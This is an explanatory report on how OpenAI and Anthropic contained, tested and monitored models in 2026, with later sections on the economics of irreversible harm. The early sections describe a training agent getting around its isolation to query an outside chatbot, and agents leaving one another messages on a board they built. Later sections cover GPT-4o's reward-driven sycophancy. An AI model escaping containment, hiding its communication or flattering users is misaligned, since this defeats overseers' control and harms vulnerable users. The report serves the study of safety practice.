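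According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, an agent in training got around its isolation on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

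Detection took a few minutes in September, down from more than a week in July. The response was slower. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had set in August, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it is trying to cut that time to zero. But in September, most of the delay came before anyone stopped the job.

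Under the rules OpenAI described on 18 November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models offline and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

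Another reason research needs tight controls is that OpenAI sometimes runs far more agents than a customer would. 日本時事新聞 gives the example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and nobody can read what each of those agents does.

When employees start using a model for ordinary work, it gains access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk, so it first tests the model's alignment, checks how easily monitors can follow its reasoning, and adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

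These reviews depend on both what a model can do and what it is about to gain access to. They suit the period before release better than a pure capability threshold because the company knows what access it is about to grant but may not yet know how capable the model is. If OpenAI had applied such a review in June, it would have had to ask whether the test environment could contain a strong hacker. The agents' use of the message board in May was already evidence that it couldn't.

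Outsiders can hardly tell how well these checks work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally. It recommends giving evaluators continuous access like an employee's, with public reports at least every quarter. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would begin such work. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, says that risks are emerging earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help develop standards but isn't seeking to impose requirements.

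### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.) Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

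Of the three, only the pause in releases concerns the public. The delay means there is no new model to steal or lose control of until January. The 14-day wait addresses sabotage and runaway research by giving staff time to study a model before it helps to build its successor. Two weeks is not long, given that OpenAI needed 12 days to trace the attack that began on 8 July, and by then its agents had been leaving one another messages for more than two months.

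The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than a tenth of its length. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

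The measure does very little to delay dangerous AI, but Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. All six weeks count toward that purpose if the staff who do this work use them well, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure whether they do.

### What a threshold required

| Measure | Reason | Did a threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August) | Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
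| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest run (summer) | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Not by itself; no model had formally reached Critical |
| OpenAI monitors training and tests that use tools, for models at Sol's level or above (August) | Mainly the break-in | Only if such work counts as large-scale internal deployment |
| OpenAI suspends training and tests of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | An agent reached the internet | Arguably, for any model at Critical |
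| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | More time for security and alignment | No |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (November) | Filters against misuse need to improve | Only if the filters had fallen below its standard for chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before research use (November) | An experiment | No |

Only the restrictions on Astra followed fairly directly from a threshold. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy lead to planned safeguards and published analysis, and none of them requires the company to postpone pretraining.

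It is partly to the companies' credit that so much was discretionary. OpenAI stopped risky work in July without waiting for a formal finding, and a rule written in 2025 could hardly have described a message board that agents built for themselves. But a company can also lift a limit it chose to impose, and it may never have said what conditions must be met first. Anthropic has named better filters as the condition for resuming releases but hasn't published a standard for "better". Such limits are harder to keep when competitors carry on, which may be why OpenAI now wants developers to act collectively and governments to intervene to help pace frontier development.

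The September suspension is the hardest to classify because Astra had been at the Critical level since 1 September. If any of the suspended work involved a model at that level, an agent's escape to the internet was good evidence that the safeguards were insufficient, and the framework would have required OpenAI to strengthen them before continuing the work.

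## How the remaining harms are tested and monitored

Most of the ways a chatbot can hurt people have no release threshold. It may encourage self-harm, make a user emotionally dependent, help with fraud or an influence campaign, produce sexual images of someone without their consent, give some groups worse answers than others, or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Companies write rules against these harms and test for them before release, then try to correct any they missed after release.

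### Rules, tests and enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a model. They also publish rules for how the model itself should behave, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic its constitution. Before a release, staff test whether the model keeps to these rules and report many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. (Google's equivalent is a model card.)

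Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It avoided giving harmful help 94.67% of the time through the API, which other businesses use to build products on the model, and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. The rate was higher on claude.ai because Anthropic adds a system prompt there, which gives the model standing instructions before a conversation starts. Anthropic also counts how often the model refuses harmless questions, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

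Some harms show up only over a whole conversation. To test for influence operations, Anthropic has another Claude model play a user who gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, in 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Partial help counts as a failure. In tests of this kind, the model being tested helped write messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce the posting schedule or fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

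Anthropic also tested whether the model could run an influence campaign itself, against simulated people. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with "Tier 2" for harmful manipulation, a threshold that isn't in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems too easy to separate strong models and no real people took part. It went ahead with the release. OpenAI restricted Astra when it couldn't tell whether the model had reached OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks.

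Once a model is public, classifiers and other detectors screen conversations for rule violations. The strictest filters are mostly for dangers that have thresholds. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5's strictest filters respond to biology, hacking and attempts to develop frontier models, and switch the user to an older model. OpenAI has extra filters for some other harms, such as graphic sexual content. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI also began sending some conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

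Companies can also act against the user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how a small team reviews the conversations of people who seem to be planning to hurt others. The reviewers can ban accounts and may tell the police if a threat is imminent. OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Bans may stop fraudsters, but to help a user who is in danger, a company has to change what the model says or bring in someone else. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert about possible self-harm, and the company defaults to its under-18 settings when it isn't confident of a user's age.

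OpenAI and Anthropic also publish occasional reports on misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page links to further reports on content moderation and child safety. Such reports cover only what a company caught, so readers can't tell from them how much it missed.

### Cases before a correction

A simple formula gives a sense of what it costs to correct a harm after release:

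cases before correction = weekly users × weekly rate of harm × weeks to detect and fix

Suppose a model has one billion weekly users and harms one in a million of them each week. If the company takes eight weeks to notice and fix the problem, there will be 8,000 cases of harm. If a tenth of those cases are permanent, 800 people will remain harmed after the company fixes the model.

Tests before release lower the rate, a gradual rollout lowers the number of users, and good monitoring lowers the number of weeks the problem lasts. If the company in this example found and fixed the problem in one week, there would be 1,000 cases, 100 of them permanent. Monitoring can prevent every case only if the company spots the dangerous replies before anyone acts on them.

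The formula assumes the rate stays the same from week to week. That is reasonable for occasional dangerous medical advice, but not for emotional dependence, which may do little harm in the first month and a lot by the twelfth.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

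A few days later, OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

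The new version flattered people, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and it replied with lines praising hunger.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its automated tests, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

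Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of these testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

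The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At a hypothetical rate of one seriously harmed user per million each week, the formula would give about 360 cases over the roughly five days the episode lasted, compared with 4,000 over eight weeks.

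Few failures are this easy to notice. Flattery appears in ordinary conversations, so many people saw it within hours and complained. A fault that affected only users in a mental health crisis would have produced far fewer complaints, and perhaps none if the model agreed with those users.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement or rough measurements and an A/B test looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release and to let volunteers try some updates early. It hadn't announced this update, but it planned to announce even subtle changes in future.

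Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy, but the company had not turned it into a test that a model had to pass. The new promise went further but still included no score at which OpenAI would have to stop.

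### Suicide risk and emotional dependence

OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons from GPT-4o was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress or dependence. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The table also gives the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations.

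| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | August version's score | October version's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The estimates are rough because the signs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1,500 of a million users show these signs, it would correctly flag 1,350 of them and wrongly flag almost 10,000 other users. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in method can change its figures considerably.

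The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the users counted would have been in distress without it, and some may have got help because of it. Applying the formula requires knowing how often the model replied badly and what happened next. OpenAI estimated that its October update had cut bad replies by 65% to 80%, but didn't say how many there were before or after. If one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million users who showed signs of suicidal planning got a dangerous reply, that would be 1,200 people a week.

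Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. In the automated tests on mental health, the failure rate fell from 73% for the August version to 8% for the October version, a drop of nearly 90%. Clinicians judged that the October version gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, an older and presumably weaker model. The two results don't contradict each other, because they came from different conversations. But OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to measure its progress, so the model may have become better at satisfying the guides than at helping people. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

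In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. In May, it had said that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. According to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it was still working on better benchmarks in this area when it launched GPT-5 in August. OpenAI took five days to withdraw a bad update, but almost six months to add a standard test for a closely related harm. During those months, its weekly users rose from 500 million to 800 million.

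Using the new tests, OpenAI reported a slight decline on mental health for the fast version of its next model, GPT-5.1. It then reported improvements with GPT-5.2. By 2026 the company was also running tests in which an AI system plays a distressed user over a long conversation and adapts to the model's replies.

On 6 August 2026, one of these tests showed a clear warning sign. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card for that month's ChatGPT update compares the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke it tripled. OpenAI found that the decline was statistically significant. If the failures were independent, the chance of ten replies in a row complying would have dropped from 71% to 35%, but failures tend to cluster in certain conversations,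 so the real difference was probably smaller.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI ran them without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. The new model still scored higher than the version from May, at 85.2%.

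However, a trial with real users can easily miss a change in something this rare. Suppose a week-long trial included a million people, 1,500 of whom showed signs of suicidal planning. If the old model replied dangerously to one in 1,000 of them, there would be one or two cases. If the new model did so three times as often, there would be four or five, and the difference could be due to chance. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that good results from users shouldn't outweigh other warnings. It didn't promise that a decline of this size would block a release, and it had not published a score that would block one.

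OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released four weeks later, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The company also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, because a single message may not show that someone is in danger.

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that monitoring misses. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful death case involving an American teenager, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. The case doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the death. But a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous reply later, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A family may also know what happened after the conversation ended, when the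 company usually doesn't.

### A correction that reached only some users

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported some regressions in how the model responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with most of them by updating the system prompt on claude.ai.

That prompt made a large difference in the September results. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 94% of them on claude.ai, but only 60% through the API without a system prompt. The margins of error are 7 and 14 points, so the gap is real, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic counts a conversation as a failure if the model responds inappropriately at any point, whereas OpenAI counts individual replies, so the companies' scores aren't comparable. The conversations are also designed to be difficult,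 so the 40% failure rate through the API is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

A system prompt is a good emergency measure because a company can change it overnight without retraining the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a business that builds a companion app on the API writes its own system prompt. Anthropic has other safeguards that also cover these apps, including detectors that run during conversations and later reviews by its staff. It found a similar gap in child safety, and there it encourages developers to add protective instructions. Without such instructions, an app's users may be talking to a model much like the one that scored 60%.

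### How failures become tests

Many of the tests that companies now run before releasing a model are based on failures of earlier models after release. OpenAI builds its main safety tests from difficult conversations with real users, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. It tests for factual errors using conversations in which users reported one. In August 2026 it began publishing separate results for users under 18, including tests on eating disorders and emotional reliance.

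Anthropic revises its tests as misuse changes. It updated its tests on tracking and surveillance in June 2026 and added long test conversations about election integrity in July. Its new influence operations test includes requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, because people who run these operations need that kind of help too.

These tests make a company less likely to repeat a known mistake, but they are less useful for finding new ones. Companies also keep replacing the tests with harder ones, so outsiders can't easily compare scores over several years.

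### What monitoring misses

Monitoring works best when a single conversation reveals the harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of seeing friends may be much worse off after a year, even if no reply broke a rule. OpenAI looks for signs that a user has become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, but it sees only what the user types. The usual measures of a product's success can also be misleading, because a dependent user comes back daily and may rate the replies highly. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o failure partly on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

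Many victims never have a reason to contact the company. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote the messages, or which one. A user who gets worse career advice because of his name can't see what the model would have told someone else. Testing before release is better than monitoring for this kind of bias, because testers can send the same question under many names and compare the answers.

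Some businesses also arrange for the provider to keep no record of what they send. Automatic filters can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can later search for patterns the filters missed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic requires all Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days. This reduces privacy but gives investigators time to connect related requests. However, 30 days is too short to show dependence that takes a year to develop.

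A company that has released a model's weights may be unable to correct the model. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point about GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw only because it ran the model itself. A developer that had released the weights could publish a better version, but people could keep using the old one, so the number of weeks in the formula would have no upper limit.

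### Learning from the public

Companies argue that some failures appear only when very many people use a model, since testers can hardly observe enough people to see a very rare harm. People also find uses that the company didn't expect. OpenAI said it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the GPT-4o update, so tests based on the previous year's conversations would have underestimated the danger.

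OpenAI describes its general approach as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". It followed that order with GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, which blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models but caused some inconvenience to harmless users. It did the reverse with the GPT-4o update, which it rolled out to everyone within two days before adding tests for sycophancy.

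The objection is that the company learns from harm to its users. The people who talked to the sycophantic GPT-4o hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and most didn't know that the model had changed. The better tests that followed didn't help anyone it had permanently harmed. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports experts' warnings that chatbots can reinforce harmful thinking, particularly in people with a history of mental illness, which suggests that those most at risk were often already struggling.

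The companies' argument is convincing for failures that nobody could have foreseen, but GPT-4o's sycophancy was foreseeable. OpenAI had a written rule against it, staff had discussed the risk, and testers had sensed that something was wrong. A few hundred test conversations in which the user held a bad idea would probably have revealed the problem without exposing anyone to it.

Delaying a model can also harm people. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced, including on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If OpenAI had delayed it because of the self-harm result, millions of people would have kept getting worse answers about their health. But OpenAI could already redirect users in acute distress to another model, so it could have released the new model for other conversations and kept the older one for those about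 self-harm until it understood why the new one had done worse.

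## What it means for a harm to be irreversible

People who call a harm irreversible may mean that the company can't withdraw the model, that nobody can fully compensate the victim, that society can't recover, or that people have lost a choice they would have liked to make later. A harm can be irreversible in one of these senses and easy to reverse in the others. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

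### A death, a leaked file and a lost election

Suppose a chatbot gives a man bad advice about his heart medicine and he dies. His death can't be undone, even though the company can correct the model that afternoon, society carries on, and lawmakers can still decide next year to ban chatbots from giving medical advice.

If a thief copies a model's weights and posts them online, the company can no longer withdraw the model or choose who uses it, although it may be months before anyone is harmed. Whether society can recover depends on what people do with the copies.

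A lost election is harder to classify. Suppose a flood of AI-written letters, like the ones Heron's users sent, tips a close race for mayor. The company can close the accounts, and the losing candidate can run again in four years but can't get the lost term back. The town can usually recover by voting the winner out, but a thirty-year contract he signed may still bind it, and if he rewrote the election rules, voters may not get a fair chance to remove him.

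In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a harm "terminal" if it destroys its targets or permanently cripples them, and "endurable" if they can recover or find ways to cope. He applies both terms to a single person, a local group and all of humanity, so the same event can be both. Death, severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence are terminal for a person. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups but endurable for humanity. Bostrom adds that an endurable harm can still be horrible.

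A usable definition of irreversible harm has to fall somewhere between harm that is permanent for a victim and harm that is permanent for humanity. If companies set release thresholds for every harm that is permanent for a victim, they would need one for anything that could lead to a death, including most of the harms they now leave to monitoring. Counting only harms that are permanent for humanity would leave out a pandemic that killed ten million people, because society would recover.

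Deciding what counts as recovery also takes judgement. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes a harm as irreversible, in the ordinary sense, when restoring the earlier state within a relevant period is impossible or extremely difficult. This makes reversibility a matter of degree, since people can restore a forest if they are willing to pay and wait. Sunstein also notes a broader sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs only one way, as when someone spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working. Permanence alone is no reason for alarm, since some permanent losses, such as that of a wisdom tooth, don't need a special policy to prevent them.

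*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade by themselves from effects that someone has to reverse. A false rumour may fade once people stop repeating it, but a stolen copy of a model won't disappear by itself.

Compensation doesn't always reverse a harm. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that it differs in kind from a loss of money, so no payment can replace it. They can believe this without thinking the species is infinitely valuable, and they still make trade-offs. A bank that loses $2 million and recovers $2 million has back what it lost, but a family awarded $2 million for a relative's death does not, though they may badly need the money. Damage measured in money is therefore usually easier to reverse than damage measured in lives, even when the sums are enormous.

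### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when environmental costs are uncertain, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can undervalue keeping a choice open. In their example, which Sunstein retells, the authorities can preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it after learning that the timber is worth more, but if they log it, they can't act on later evidence that it was worth more standing. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

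Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose a finished model would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it in either period will cause a permanent loss of 150 in the second period instead of that period's benefit, and withdrawing it after release won't prevent the loss.

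If the company releases the model now, it gains 10 in the first period. In the second, it has a 90% chance of gaining another 10, an expected gain of 9, and a 10% chance of losing 150, an expected loss of 15. Releasing now is therefore worth 10 + 9 − 15 = 4. If the company waits and learns nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so it should never release the model, and waiting is worth 0. A company that compares 4 with 0 will release now.

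But suppose the company's testers can find out during the first period whether the model is dangerous. The company can then release the model in the second period only if it is safe, which makes waiting worth 9. Waiting is now better than releasing immediately, because the company gives up a certain gain of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 15.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting when information will arrive minus the value of waiting when it won't, which here is 9 − 0 = 9. The paper compares it to a tax on the irreversible choice. If the company deducts 9 from the value of releasing now, it gets −5, which is less than the 0 it would get from waiting without new information. With that deduction, even a company that ignored the chance to learn would correctly decide to wait.

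Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. If the model's benefit in the first period were 20 instead of 10, releasing now would be worth 14 and waiting would still be worth 9, so the company should release the model even though it can't undo the possible loss. In Arrow and Fisher's theory, irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but isn't by itself a reason to rule it out.

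If the company can find out whether the model is dangerous while it is in use, and withdraw it before any loss, releasing now is worth 10 + 9 = 19 instead of 4. The increase comes from being able to stop the danger in time, since the danger is just as likely and would be just as large if nobody acted.

Tests are rarely perfect, and a weak test can make waiting pointless. If the testers catch 80% of dangerous models and never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 9 − 3 = 6. If they catch only two thirds, waiting is worth 4, the same as releasing now. With a worse test, the company would do better to release now. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance.

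The value of keeping a choice open can be large. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly hypothetical case about land in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. The plant lives for several years and is immune to several major corn viruses, so breeders might use it to grow cheaper corn. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit. Developing the land had an expected future value of $3.1 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for preserving it. Even so, keeping the choice open was worth $328 million, and they concluded that developing the land was justified only if the immediate gain from doing so exceeded that of preserving it by more than this amount.

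### When waiting closes options

Delay can itself be irreversible, unlike in the redwood example, where the trees will still be there next year. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, examined the case of a polluted lake. If the authorities control the pollution and later find that the lake was in no danger, they can allow it again, but if they wait and the lake passes a critical point, they can't restore what it has lost.

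A model that finds diseases early might be more like pollution control than like logging. Suppose some patients would die during the first period without it, a further loss of 8. Waiting would then be worth 9 − 8 = 1, while releasing now would be worth 4. The theory can handle such cases if someone counts the losses from delay, but the irreversibility of release is then not enough to justify waiting.

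The irreversibility effect is less certain when the company can choose how much to release than when, as in the example, it must release fully or not at all. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to exchange benefits now for benefits later.

A company might also have good reason to give up some flexibility. Sunstein calls this "precommitment value" and illustrates it with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An if-then rule works the same way. A company that keeps every option open can still release a dangerous model when a competitor is about to overtake it. So before release, it may want to leave the decision about the model open but commit to the rule for making that decision.

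People can lose an option without deciding to give it up. Sunstein discusses a judgment by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about American officials who begin a project before studying its environmental effects. Breyer thought courts should take account of people's reluctance to tear down what they have already built. If the study arrives when the project is nearly finished, it will probably make little difference. A company that can switch off a model in a minute may be similarly reluctant to do so once thousands of businesses have built products on it.

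### Precaution on both sides

Many governments have written irreversibility into their rules for uncertain dangers. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

Sunstein defends a more limited version, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible loss is should be willing to pay extra to keep the ability to prevent it, with the amount depending on the details. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's theory, but regulators can use it without the probabilities that the two-period example requires.

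Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions often risk irreversible losses too. If a country burns less coal to protect the climate, it may build more nuclear power stations, which bring permanent risks of their own. If a judge blocks a logging road to protect a forest, nobody can remove the diseased trees, and the infection may spread through the whole forest. In its strongest form, the principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this version "literally paralyzing" because it also forbids regulation and inaction, since both create risks.

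The objection defeats the strong version of the principle and makes the limited version less useful. If officials have to weigh the likelihood and size of the losses on every side, they are already doing most of what a careful comparison requires. The principle is still useful for deciding what to do while the evidence is incomplete, as it was when OpenAI restricted work on Astra.

### Harms that allow no second attempt

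Bostrom is mainly concerned with existential risks, which could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by going through them many times. Bostrom argues that this approach can't work for an existential risk because nobody would be able to learn from the disaster, so people have to anticipate the danger and pay for prevention before it has ever happened.

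Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, makes the same case and says that such risks "allow no second chances". Besides extinction, he includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a world locked into a terrible form of society. Both would leave survivors, who might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to correct it.

People can still learn something from smaller disasters and near misses. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. Ord describes a near miss on 27 October 1962, when American warships dropped warning charges around a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact. The captain, who thought war might have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, their consent would have been enough to fire it. But the commander of the flotilla, Vasili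 Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused to consent.

A navy could learn from this near miss, rather than from a nuclear war, that it should require more than two people's consent to use a nuclear weapon. But navies can learn from near misses only if someone reports them, and Ord says this one became known only recently. The same reasoning supports the California and New York laws that require developers to report some incidents in which nobody was hurt.

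The main difficulty with this account is that an enormous possible loss can make every other consideration irrelevant. Suppose the possible loss in the two-period example were a trillion instead of 150. Waiting to learn the truth would then be better unless the chance of danger were below one in 100 billion, and no test could show that it was that low. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The essay also argues that humanity can recover from its technological mistakes. That may well be true of past mistakes, but they are weak evidence about future ones, because nobody would be alive to study the record if humanity had failed to recover.

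What people might do to prevent such a catastrophe is also a danger. *Democratising Risk* describes a "techno-utopian" approach to existential risk, which treats avoiding catastrophe as an overwhelming moral duty that can call for exceptional actions. A government with enough power to prevent every existential risk could become impossible to remove. Ord counts a permanently bad society as an existential catastrophe, so by his definition a measure meant to prevent one existential catastrophe could cause another.

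These objections are reasons to use the argument only where there is a plausible route to a harm that nobody could survive or reverse. Few harms from AI models meet that standard, but smaller harms can also leave the people affected without a second attempt. Bostrom observes that a limited nuclear war could be terminal for the cities it destroyed. Other cities could learn from it to improve their defences, but this would not help the people who had lived in the destroyed ones.

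### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every error could make people less safe. Before a reactor broke down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, he had argued that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. Days after the accident, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had proved him wrong and took it as evidence that risk is part of life.

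Wildavsky gave the theory in full in his later book, *Searching for Safety*. He argued that resilience, or learning from errors and recovering in better shape, usually protects people better than trying to prevent harm in advance. In one of his examples, given on the website Contemporary Thinkers, if a government bans a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that people know much less about. He also held that most improvements in medicine and product design came from trial and error, so a rule that fixes today's safest practice can prevent the discovery of a safer one.

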